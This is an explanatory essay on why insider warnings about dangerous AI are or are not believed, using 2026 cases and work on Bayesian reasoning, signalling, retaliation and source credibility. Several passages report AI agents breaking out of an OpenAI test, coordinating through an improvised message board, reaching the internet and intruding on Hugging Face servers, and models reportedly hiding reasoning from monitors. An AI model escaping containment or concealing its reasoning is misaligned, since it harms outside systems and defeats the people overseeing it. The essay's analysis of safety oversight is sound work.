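# What determines whether insider warnings about dangerous AI capabilities are believed

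## Insider warnings and what it means to believe them

An insider warning is a statement by a current or former employee or contractor that their organisation's product or conduct is dangerous. In July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test and attacked outside computer systems. Months earlier, two employees had e-mailed top executives to say they feared the company was not monitoring its tests properly, but the e-mails changed nothing. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, in a series of social media posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight.

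The account of the e-mails comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report to it. The figure for Coxon's posts is from Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). We can't conclude from this evidence that nobody believed the e-mails or that everybody believed the posts. The executives may have believed every word of the e-mails and still pressed on with the tests, and the figure for the posts counts everyone they reached, whether or not they were convinced.

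The e-mail writers and Coxon all gave insider warnings. The e-mail writers were also whistleblowers in the plain sense, meaning insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

### Why the evidence sits inside the companies

Most of these warnings concern frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The models that qualify change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among its examples for March 2025, but newer models have long since overtaken both.

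Developers test such models, and use them for their own research, before anyone outside can try them. In the July 2026 break-out, by OpenAI's own account, much of the activity came from a research model that existed only inside the company, and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the test would show what the model could do. No customer or academic could have found this out by using ChatGPT. Anthropic's practice looks similar. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's statements that its staff used the Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, and that a preview version made them four times as productive on average.

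Outsiders can learn about a released product without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it and rivals take it apart. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model in internal use gets none of this outside scrutiny, so information about it leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. They add that the internal version is often riskier. Companies run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or start training runs. They contrast AI companies with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must send their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether AI companies even put their internal systems through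 the assessments they publish for released ones.

The gap between what insiders and outsiders can see seems to be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Outsiders can check part of this, because an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and any competent mathematician can read a proof. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, but outsiders have only the sources' word for this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that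 it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen by default. He reasons that as progress speeds up, the same delay of a few months covers a larger jump in ability. He also argues that preparing a public release (filters, legal review, secure hosting) slows down the research that a leading company cares about most. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement, but if it is right, outsiders will depend more on insiders.

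Working at the company does not guarantee access to the evidence. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how many employees can use their internal models and how senior those employees are. An employee who cannot use these models may know little more about them than a well-read outsider.

### Noticed, believed, acted on, borne out

Ordinary talk about whether people "listened" to a warning conflates four things, each of which can happen without the others. People notice a warning when it reaches them and they take in what it alleges. They believe it when they come to think the claim is probably true. They act on it when they do something they would not otherwise have done. Later events or records confirm it when they show that the claim was true.

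Coxon's posts show that a warning can attract far more attention than belief. AI companies have advertised the dangers of their own technology, and sceptics have long seen this as a way to make the products sound all-powerful. Coxon felt the need to say that the posts were not a "marketing stunt", but at least some readers probably dismissed them as publicity.

Believing a warning does not guarantee action. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, so few people are likely to be better placed to judge the warning.

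People can also act on a warning without believing it. A manager who thinks an engineer is wrong may still repeat a test because it takes only an afternoon. Investigators routinely act before deciding whether a claim is true. When the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the break-out in August 2026, it needed only an open question.

People inside a company can notice signs of a real danger and do nothing. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In May an internal team saw AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) passing messages through an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the same board to move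 through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A software alert is not an insider warning, but this one went through the same stages. The staff seem to have had the facts right but misjudged how much they mattered.

It is fairer to judge a warning by whether its specific claim was true when the person made it than by what happened afterwards. Acting on a warning can prevent the event that would have shown it was right. If OpenAI had stopped the test in June, there would probably have been no intrusion, and whoever had called for the halt might now look overcautious. A disaster also does not prove everything that someone said beforehand. The break-out makes the two employees' worry about monitoring look well founded, but it does not by itself show that the safeguards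 they wanted would have prevented it.

Belief also comes in degrees, and a listener can believe some things about a warning but not others. They can be sure that an employee is sincere and still think the employee is mistaken, or accept that a company skipped a test but doubt that skipping it was dangerous.

### Who hears a warning, and what they can check

Warnings usually go first to people close to the evidence, and later to people further from it. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally first, generally more than once. Almost all then try an official channel, according to the journalist, and go to the press or legislators only when that fails.

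Managers can check the most because they can read the logs, rerun the test and question the person who raised the alarm, but they also have a release date to meet. Board members can demand documents and hire outside reviewers, though they usually see what management puts in front of them. A board or management team that wants an independent view can bring in a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or examines safety practices. Charnock and colleagues describe one such visit, in which David Rein of METR, a non-profit evaluator, was given real access and spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. He found several new, specific vulnerabilities that the company could fix.

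Regulators see much less. According to Kwon and Casper, the rules as of January 2026 were limited. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report serious incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives officials the underlying test data or an independent way to verify the summaries. A proposed federal bill would let officials request code, data and the models themselves, but they would first have to know which company to look at. An insider can tell them, and the tip is useful even to an official who does not yet believe it. As the Alabama case shows, state attorneys general can demand records once they have opened an investigation.

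Journalists cannot run an unreleased model, but they can read documents, look for other employees who tell the same story, and put the allegation to the company. The New York Times viewed the employees' messages; Mills collected a large number of sources and printed both companies' replies. Lawmakers can take testimony and, in some legislatures, compel documents, but they often respond well before doing either. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, endorsed them on social media and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Members of the public can try only the released models, not the ones at issue, and otherwise have to decide whom to trust. They are the largest audience and the least able to check a warning, and it often reaches them only after people better able to check it have rejected it.

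### What AI warnings claim

How thoroughly a warning can be checked depends on what the insider alleges and who is listening. Most AI warnings contain one or more of four kinds of claim. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of claim | Invented example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim: what a model can do | An engineer says an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network unaided | An independent team repeats the test on the same version of the model, with the same tools |
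| Process claim: what a company did or failed to do | A tester says the company released a model without the bioweapons test that its own policy requires | The policy, the dated test records and the release approval |
| Incident report: a particular event took place | A contractor says a model copied customer passwords to an outside server last Tuesday | System logs, and the records of whoever owns the server |
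| Forecast: what later models will do or cause | A departing researcher says the company will lose control of its models within two years | Nothing at the time; listeners can only examine the reasoning and the forecaster's past record |

One clean success shows that a model can do something, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. An incident confirmed by the logs, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, also shows that the model has that capability.

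Process claims are often the easiest to confirm, because companies keep records. But a confirmed process claim shows only that someone broke a rule, and the model may have been harmless. A regulator may also have nothing to enforce. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

Real warnings mix these types of claim. Coxon's posts combined a process claim, that Anthropic and OpenAI put beating competitors ahead of safety, with a forecast that their systems would soon be able to "hack anything". One of the researchers Mills interviewed made a conditional forecast that if companies keep making models smarter, the models will eventually trick the people who supervise them. Listeners who confirm the checkable part of a mixed warning can easily extend their confidence to the rest, and those who find the forecast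 far-fetched may reject a process claim that an hour of checking records would have settled.

### Evidence, position and framing

Whether a listener believes a warning plausibly depends on three factors: evidence, position and framing. Evidence is whatever comes with the claim, which may be a log file, an internal memo, a test that others can repeat, or only the insider's considered judgement. Position covers who the insider is, what their job let them see, whether they still work there, and what they stand to gain or lose by speaking. Framing is what a report stresses, such as the alleged danger or the motives of the person alleging it. Transformer gives the standard example of framing, in which companies sometimes dispute whether the source of a damaging story is a "whistleblower" or merely a disgruntled employee. The same person can be both, and neither label shows whether the source's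 documents are genuine.

An insider's position is often disputed too, especially where there may have been retaliation, which means punishing an employee for reporting, for example by dismissal or demotion. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees said that the company had fired them on pretexts, as punishment for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Nobody disputes that they were dismissed, but listeners will see them as people punished for candour if they accept the employees' account, and as people with a grievance if they accept the company's.

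The insider's position and the warning's framing probably matter least when the evidence is strongest, because an authentic log contains the same information whoever provides it. A forecast has no such record behind it, so listeners have little to judge it by except the speaker's reasoning and standing.

The aim is to help listeners tell true warnings from false ones, which making every warning more persuasive would not do. Disbelief did serious harm in July 2026 if the early warnings were as sound as they now look. Sabin reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. False alarms also do harm, because they delay useful products, put innocent colleagues under suspicion and leave people less patient with the next warning. Bommasani and colleagues caution that overly broad criteria for reporting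 AI incidents "risk drowning signal in noise". Executives also worry, legitimately in Transformer's view, that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

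## When a listener has reason to believe a warning

A warning is good evidence of a danger if insiders would be much less likely to give it when the danger was not real. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a departing employee announces that a company's unreleased model can break into hospital networks. Suppose also that an employee in this position would speak up 30% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, since some people misread tests and a few bear grudges. The likelihood ratio is then 3.

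The listener also needs a view of how probable the claim was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a warning multiplies those odds by 3, they become 3 to 9, or 25%. The listener is two and a half times as confident but still thinks the claim is probably false, so someone who remains doubtful after a warning may still have taken it into account.

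Suppose the employee hands over a test log showing the break-in, and a log like this would turn up 50% of the time if the claim were true and 1% of the time if it were false, through forgery or a grading error. The ratio is 50, so the log on its own raises the listener's confidence in the claim from 10% to about 85%.

Extra witnesses corroborate a warning only if they are independent, meaning their support does not depend on the person making the claim. Three employees who each reached the same conclusion separately have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which takes the listener to 75%. If two of them heard it from the third, they would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so the listener should stay at 25%. When a journalist cites two dozen sources, it matters a good deal how many of them saw the evidence themselves.

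| Evidence (assumed numbers) | Ratio | Belief if the listener starts at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One departing employee | 3 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| Three employees repeating one source | 3 | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| Three independent employees | 27 | 21% | 75% | 96% |
| A test log | 50 | 34% | 85% | 98% |

Reasonable people can therefore hear the same warning and still disagree widely about how likely the danger is. A legislator who thought it had a 1% chance of being real and an engineer who thought it had a 50% chance should both triple their odds after the employee speaks, which puts the legislator at about 3% and the engineer at 75%.

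With the same assumptions, an employee who leaves without saying anything lowers the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 8%. If ten employees who all saw the same tests leave, and only one gives a warning, belief should drop to about 3%. But this assumes that all ten felt free to speak. If fear of retaliation cuts the chance of speaking to 3% when the danger is real and 1% when it is not, the silence of the other nine offers very little reassurance, and the lone warning should raise belief from 10% to about 22%.

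### Words that cost nothing

The ratio of 3 was an assumption. Economists have studied what makes such a ratio high or low when the speaker wants something from the listener. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending a message, true or false, carries no direct penalty. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender can credibly reveal only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

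Suppose the danger from a model falls on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A manager wants the strength of the company's response to match the danger, while a safety engineer, who worries more about accidents, wants it 10 points stronger. If the manager believed any exact number the engineer reported, the engineer would report a danger of 50 as 60. The manager would expect this and subtract 10, the engineer would add more, and soon the manager could learn nothing from the numbers.

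A less precise message can still be credible. The engineer says "low" for any danger below 30 and "high" for anything above it, and the manager responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. At a danger of exactly 30, the engineer wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so the engineer gains nothing by mislabelling the danger. If the engineer wanted a response only 2 points stronger than the manager did, a scale of up to five grades would be credible. If the difference were 25 points or more, the manager would learn nothing from the engineer's message.

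Sobel and Crawford showed that communication can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are closer. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything when their interests are the same and nothing when they are exactly opposed.

A researcher known to favour halting AI development at almost any level of danger gives a legislator little information by calling for a halt, even if the researcher is completely honest, because the researcher would have made the same call if the danger were much lower. A company's assurance that it takes safety seriously also provides little information, because companies have reason to give it whether their safeguards are good or bad.

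### What a sacrifice proves

People who can't make their words credible can sometimes do something costly instead. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how this works with education. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After paying for the education, the less productive workers would have 0.5, compared with 1 if they skipped it, so they skip it. The more productive workers would have 1.25 instead of 1, so they get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though in this example education makes nobody more productive. This would not work if education cost everyone the same.

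Resigning or giving up shares can work similarly. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous gives up the money for a chance to prevent harm and perhaps an easier conscience, while someone making the story up gets only attention. The sacrifice is therefore easier for sincere people to accept. This is why observers took notice when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and put his equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

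The cost of giving a warning is evidence that an insider is sincere, but not that they are right. Spence notes that the cost of a signal can track one kind of ability and not another. An engineer who has misread a log will give up just as much to warn people as one who has read it correctly.

The odds calculation shows how much a sacrifice can raise a listener's belief. In the example, employees raised false alarms 10% of the time. Suppose that 4 of those 10 percentage points come from liars and 6 from people who are honestly mistaken. A sacrifice that deters all the liars and nobody else raises the ratio from 3 to 30/6, or 5, and the listener's belief from 25% to 36%. A bigger sacrifice cannot raise it further, because there are no liars left to deter. If all the false alarms were honest mistakes, giving up money would add nothing. A costly resignation might settle the doubts of readers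 who dismissed Jacob Coxon's posts as publicity, but not those of readers who thought Coxon was sincere and wrong.

Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts Spence's kind of signal with "burned money", a loss that is the same size whatever the sender privately knows. Forfeited shares look a lot like burned money, because the insider loses about the same amount whether or not the warning is accurate. The size of the loss may still be a useful sign of how grave the insider thinks the danger is, since most people would give up more to stop a disaster than a nuisance, but the insider could be mistaken.

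Listeners also get much less feedback than the employers in Spence's job market, who find out how productive their recruits are and correct their beliefs before the next round of hiring. This is partly because acting on a warning can remove the danger that would have tested it. Most insiders warn the public only once, so listeners have no record of past warnings to check. And a contractor on an hourly wage may be unable to afford to resign when a senior researcher with valuable shares could, so not resigning is weak evidence of insincerity.

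### Facts that a speaker can hide but not change

A log is different because its contents are evidence for or against the claim itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two standard ways of modelling communication: cheap talk, where the speaker can lie at will, and verifiable disclosure, where the speaker can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. Anyone holding authentic test records is roughly in the second situation.

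Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed verifiable disclosure through a salesman who may conceal data about a product but may not misreport it. A sensible buyer assumes that anything concealed is bad, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. Suppose each company grades its model's safeguards from A to D. Companies with an A publish their grade. Readers then infer that a silent company has a B at best, so companies with a B publish too, and then companies with a C. Only companies with a D stay silent, and readers can infer their grade from the silence.

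Milgrom states that this depends on the buyer being able to detect concealment. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an AI company is concealing something, because they don't know which tests it ran. If the company has published nothing about its model's ability to attack hospitals, it may be hiding an alarming result or it may never have tested for it.

An insider can help here without leaking the result. Suppose an employee reveals only that the company ran a hospital test in May, and an official confirms this from a booking or an invoice. The official can then ask for that specific result. A refusal counts against the company, but it should count less than it would against Milgrom's salesman, because companies may also withhold results to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers.

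Insiders select their evidence too. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. For an insider trying to prove a danger, the favourable documents are the alarming ones. A journalist who receives five leaked memos out of thousands should therefore assume that the others are no more alarming than the mildest of the five. The same reasoning applies to five reassuring memos from the company.

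Selection can also weaken strong evidence. The log in the example had a ratio of 50 because only 1% of such logs would show a break-in by mistake. If the employee had 40 logs to search, and the mistakes were independent, there would be a 33% chance that at least one log showed a break-in by mistake. The ratio for "there is a log that shows a break-in" falls to about 3, and the listener is back at 25%, the same as with the employee's word alone. The listener can correct for this by asking for all 40 logs, since about 20 of them should show a break-in if the model really had the ability.

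### Honest people with lopsided knowledge

The employee with the one striking log might have hidden the other 39 or never seen them. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) summarises a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken that separated these two problems. Listeners suspect a knowledge bias when they think a speaker has a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of the speaker's background or limited access to information. They suspect a reporting bias when they think the speaker is unwilling to report the facts accurately.

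In the experiment, a candidate for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict pollution controls. A past career in environmental causes suggested a knowledge bias, and an audience of environmentalists suggested a reporting bias. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive. Participants thought the candidate with the environmental career was sincere, but in Wood's words, "sincerity did not imply a valid position".

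Listeners may suspect safety staff of knowledge bias because of the work they do. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, spend their days studying its failures, often with the safeguards switched off, and see few of the ordinary conversations that go well. Many probably took the job because they already thought AI was dangerous. None of this makes them dishonest. Product staff have the opposite problem because they mostly hear about what customers want and whether the model delivers it.

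Safety staff can bias their reports in either direction. One engineer might leave reassuring test results out of a memo to delay a release, while another might tone the memo down because the boss wants to ship. Understatement may be just as common as exaggeration, though outsiders tend to worry about exaggeration. Managers who receive only softened memos could honestly believe that nobody warned them.

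The two biases call for different checks. To check for knowledge bias, the listener can ask how many attacks the red team tried, how it chose them and whether they still worked with the safeguards on, and then ask someone who sees a different part of the system. Probing a red-teamer's honesty doesn't address this bias. To deal with reporting bias, the listener needs the complete record, or at least a second person who has seen it.

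A warning is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's expected bias. Suppose a head of sales would raise the alarm 6% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 6, twice that of the departing employee, even though the head of sales probably knows less about the model. Safety staff still deserve weight because they have the closest view of the evidence. How much to discount their warnings depends on how often people in their position raise false alarms, which nobody outside the company is likely to know.

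### When acting on a report exposes the reporter

So far the accused company has done nothing to influence who speaks. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, ask what someone in charge can infer from reports that nobody can verify when the accused can punish the person who made them. Their model has three players, called the principal, the agent and the monitor. In an AI setting these could be a regulator, a manager who may skip a required safety test, and an engineer who would know about it. Simplified, the game runs like this:

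1. The regulator settles how often it will inspect after a report and how often it will inspect without one.
2. The manager decides whether to skip the test, and whether to threaten the engineer with dismissal if inspectors turn up.
3. The engineer sees what the manager did and either reports it or stays silent.
4. The regulator inspects, or doesn't, at the rates it chose.
5. The manager can see the inspectors but not the engineer's message, and carries out any threat if they come.

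Suppose the regulator inspects after 80% of reports and never otherwise. An inspection therefore proves that the engineer reported, so reporting brings an 80% chance of dismissal, and an engineer who needs the job stays silent. No inspectors come, and the manager never has to carry out the threat of dismissal, so loses nothing by making it. The regulator receives no reports, just as it would if every manager ran every test.

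Now suppose the regulator also inspects 40% of the time when it has heard nothing. An inspection is then only twice as likely after a report as after silence, so it gives the manager much less evidence that the engineer reported. Threats also become riskier for the manager, who will sometimes have to dismiss an engineer who kept quiet. Say a guilty manager loses 10 units from an inspection and another 15, in legal trouble and lost work, from dismissing the engineer. A manager who silences the engineer expects to lose 40% of 25, which is 10. One who makes no threat, and whose engineer reports, expects to lose 80% of 10, which is 8, so threatening now leaves the manager worse off. If random inspections happened only 20% of the time, the expected loss from silencing the engineer would be just 5, and the manager would still do it.

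Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that a policy that responds to the monitor's messages also gives the agent a signal, which the agent can use to target threats efficiently. The regulator therefore hears more from the monitor if its inspections depend less closely on those messages.

The model also gives a reason to be careful with counts of reports. If a regulator starts following up every tip and then stops receiving them, managers may be behaving better or making more threats. In the example, whether the manager gains from a threat depends on the ratio between the two inspection rates, so halving both, to 40% and 20%, leaves the manager just as unwilling to threaten as before. A regulator that keeps this ratio fixed while changing the overall amount of inspection can be more confident that a change in the number of reports reflects a change in conduct.

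Random inspections require the regulator to inspect some blameless companies and leave some true reports without a follow-up, which would be hard to defend if a report concerned an attack already under way. They also protect the engineer only while the manager cannot see the message, so they do little for someone who has spoken publicly. AI insiders perhaps face a more basic difficulty, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely largely on what companies report, which leaves officials few routine inspections in which to hide a tip. If three people knew about a skipped test, a demand for the records of that test narrows the suspects to three. Another way to reduce this exposure would be an information escrow, which holds a report sealed until a condition is met, such as the arrival of a second matching report.

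When witnesses fear retaliation, multiplying the strength of their reports can also overstate the evidence. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who risk punishment for reporting them. If a court adds up the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence, and the penalty is severe, the reports can become almost uninformative. Offenders behave so that when one witness has seen an offence, the others are less likely to have seen one, which breaks the independence assumed in the calculation of 27. Three employees who describe the same skipped test probably provide better evidence than three who each make a different, vague allegation about the same company.

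### Prejudice against the speaker

A listener can also misjudge a warning because of who is giving it. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title term for cases in which a hearer, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her opening example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered the man she was about to marry. The man's father dismisses her suspicion, saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts."

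Fricker accepts that hearers have to judge speakers quickly and that a stereotype can be a proper shortcut. In the odds calculation, a listener who gives less weight to warnings from a group that really does raise more false alarms is using the right ratio. The injustice arises when the stereotype embodies a prejudice. The hearer then wrongs the speaker as a person capable of knowing things, and may also miss something true. This can happen without malice. Fricker thinks the father may mean well and not notice that he is using gender to silence Marge. She also argues that shared images of what women or working-class people are like can influence even people who don't believe those images.

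Well-paid engineers don't fit this account well. Their education and employers usually give them extra credibility on technical matters, and few people grow up with a prejudice against machine-learning researchers. But Fricker distinguishes systematic testimonial injustice from an incidental kind, where the prejudice is confined to one setting, such as a journal whose referees are prejudiced against authors who use a particular research method. An engineer could be in much the same position as those authors if managers dismiss anything from a "doomer", a disparaging word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

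The label "whistleblower" may work similarly. *Resistance Will Be Futile* (2020), which compares two whistleblowing cases, argues that the stigma is temporary and depends on the relationship between the people involved, though researchers have largely treated it as lasting. If the paper is right, an engineer might be shunned at one company and admired at the next, whereas prejudice about race or gender tends to affect a person wherever they go.

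Even where prejudice is plausible, it is hard to prove. The Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare project (2024) argues that, on a strict reading of Fricker, an observer must establish that the hearer has an implicit prejudice about the speaker's identity, that the speaker got less credibility than was due, and that the prejudice was the cause. The case of the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives would probably fail this test on public evidence, since the executives' reply points to the release schedule and not to any view of the employees. It would also be very difficult to show that a listener gave too little credibility to a forecast about later models, because nobody can agree on a likelihood ratio.

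The account fits some AI insiders much better than others. Kenny and Batishcheva (2025), in *Whistleblowing as disclosure injustice*, argue from an analysis of gender that whistleblowers' social group affects how credible they seem and how much support they get for coming forward. They find that "collective shields" help whistleblowers who would otherwise be exposed to reprisals, partly by making up for their lack of credibility. A woman on a mostly male research team, or a contractor abroad who labels training data, may need such a shield more than a celebrated scientist does.

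Fricker also recognises the opposite error, credibility excess, in which prejudice leads listeners to believe a speaker more than they should. This may be the more common mistake with senior AI researchers. On the numbers assumed above, a listener who thinks a warning is 10% likely to be true should raise that to 85% after seeing an authentic log from an unknown contractor, but only to 25% after hearing a departing employee's unsupported word. The employee's fame should change the second figure only if famous people raise fewer false alarms.

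## Experiments on who is believed

Experimenters can measure how much the speaker matters by giving people the same message under different names. In the classic Yale experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students a booklet of four short articles, each with an author or publication named at the end. Each article had two versions that used much the same facts but reached opposite conclusions. Either version could carry the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted.

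One article was about whether anyone could build a practicable atomic submarine at the time. Some students saw it attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and 94% of the class had rated him trustworthy. Others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then again straight after reading and once more four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the main results are based on 244 readings. For each source, the researchers took the share of readers whose opinions moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted the share whose opinions moved away.

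Straight after reading, this net shift was 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article it was 36% (a net nine students out of 25) and zero. The effect didn't appear on every topic. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist produced a slightly larger shift than *Fortune* magazine.

The name also affected how students judged the evidence. Among those who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, compared with 51% when it was not. Among those who had disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50% and 37%. The students' prior opinions therefore mattered about as much as the source. They learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz. A manager at an AI company could likewise remember the details of a memo and still reject it because of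 who wrote it.

After four weeks the gap had closed. The net shift had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to 14% for distrusted ones, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. They did not expect this to happen when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that they think of both together. The sleeper effect would therefore probably give little help to an insider whom the public distrusts and whose name appears in every story about the warning.

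Oppenheimer was also far more expert than *Pravda*'s writers, so the submarine result doesn't show whether students were responding to expertise or honesty. And because no students read an unsigned version, we can't tell how much of the difference came from trust in one source and how much from distrust of the other. Trusting the source didn't necessarily make students more accurate, either. Some read, under Oppenheimer's name, that a practicable atomic submarine was not yet possible, but the US Navy had one at sea by early 1955.

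### Speaking against one's own interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) studied whether a speaker with a poor reputation could overcome it by taking an unexpected side. Textbooks, including Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, repeat the example of a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement and was very persuasive. Listeners couldn't attribute the argument to self-interest, because a criminal would be worse off if people accepted it.

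Arguing against one's own interests helps counter a suspicion of reporting bias but does much less about knowledge bias. The criminal had experience of the police, but other people who argue against their own interests can be badly informed.

The effect also depends on what listeners think the speaker's interests are. An employee with valuable shares who criticises the company appears to be speaking against their own interests, like the criminal in the experiment. If the same person has left to found a rival or to campaign for regulation, some listeners will decide that the warning is meant to help the new company or campaign.

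### Anonymous allegations

An anonymous report gives the listener very little information about the reporter's expertise or motive. Nobody should now rely on the best-known experiment on how investigators react to such reports. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) describes giving 83 experienced audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, an allegation of false financial reporting by executives. The paper reports that the directors found the allegation less credible and put fewer resources into investigating it when it was anonymous, and also when it threatened their own reputations. A 2010 UNH press release, *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*, publicised the result before the paper was in print.

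The journal retracted the paper in 2015. James Hunton had supplied the data and, when asked, provided no evidence that they were genuine. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reports that Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge, and that Jacob Rose, his co-author on this paper, asked for the retraction. The official notice says that the validity of the data cannot be confirmed, so the paper is no longer evidence for its finding, though the finding might still be true.

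Guthrie (2008), in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, later adapted the case for 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 deputies. They averaged 13 years of internal auditing experience. Each read either an anonymous or a signed report of accounting fraud. The report accused the culprits of either bypassing the company's financial controls or exploiting serious weaknesses in controls that had already been evaluated. The second accusation reflected worse on the auditors themselves.

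The auditors found anonymous reports less credible but did not allocate significantly less money to investigating them. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately set their doubts aside. They also found reports less credible when the reports attributed the wrongdoing to weak controls. Auditors who read those reports felt more responsible for the wrongdoing but did not feel a significantly greater threat to their reputations, so the evidence that they were protecting themselves is mixed.

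The journal article that followed, *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), reported results for 79 participants. The auditors again found anonymous reports less credible. This time, they also allocated more resources to allegations about weak controls, even though they found those allegations less believable. The difference in resources may not be a solid result, because the earlier account found none. Allocating resources this way would still be sensible, because a serious but unlikely weakness can deserve more checking than a minor but likely one.

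Guthrie also contrasted these diligent auditors with the audit committees, which seemed reluctant to pay for investigations. The evidence about the committees came from Hunton's data, so the contrast is no longer supported.

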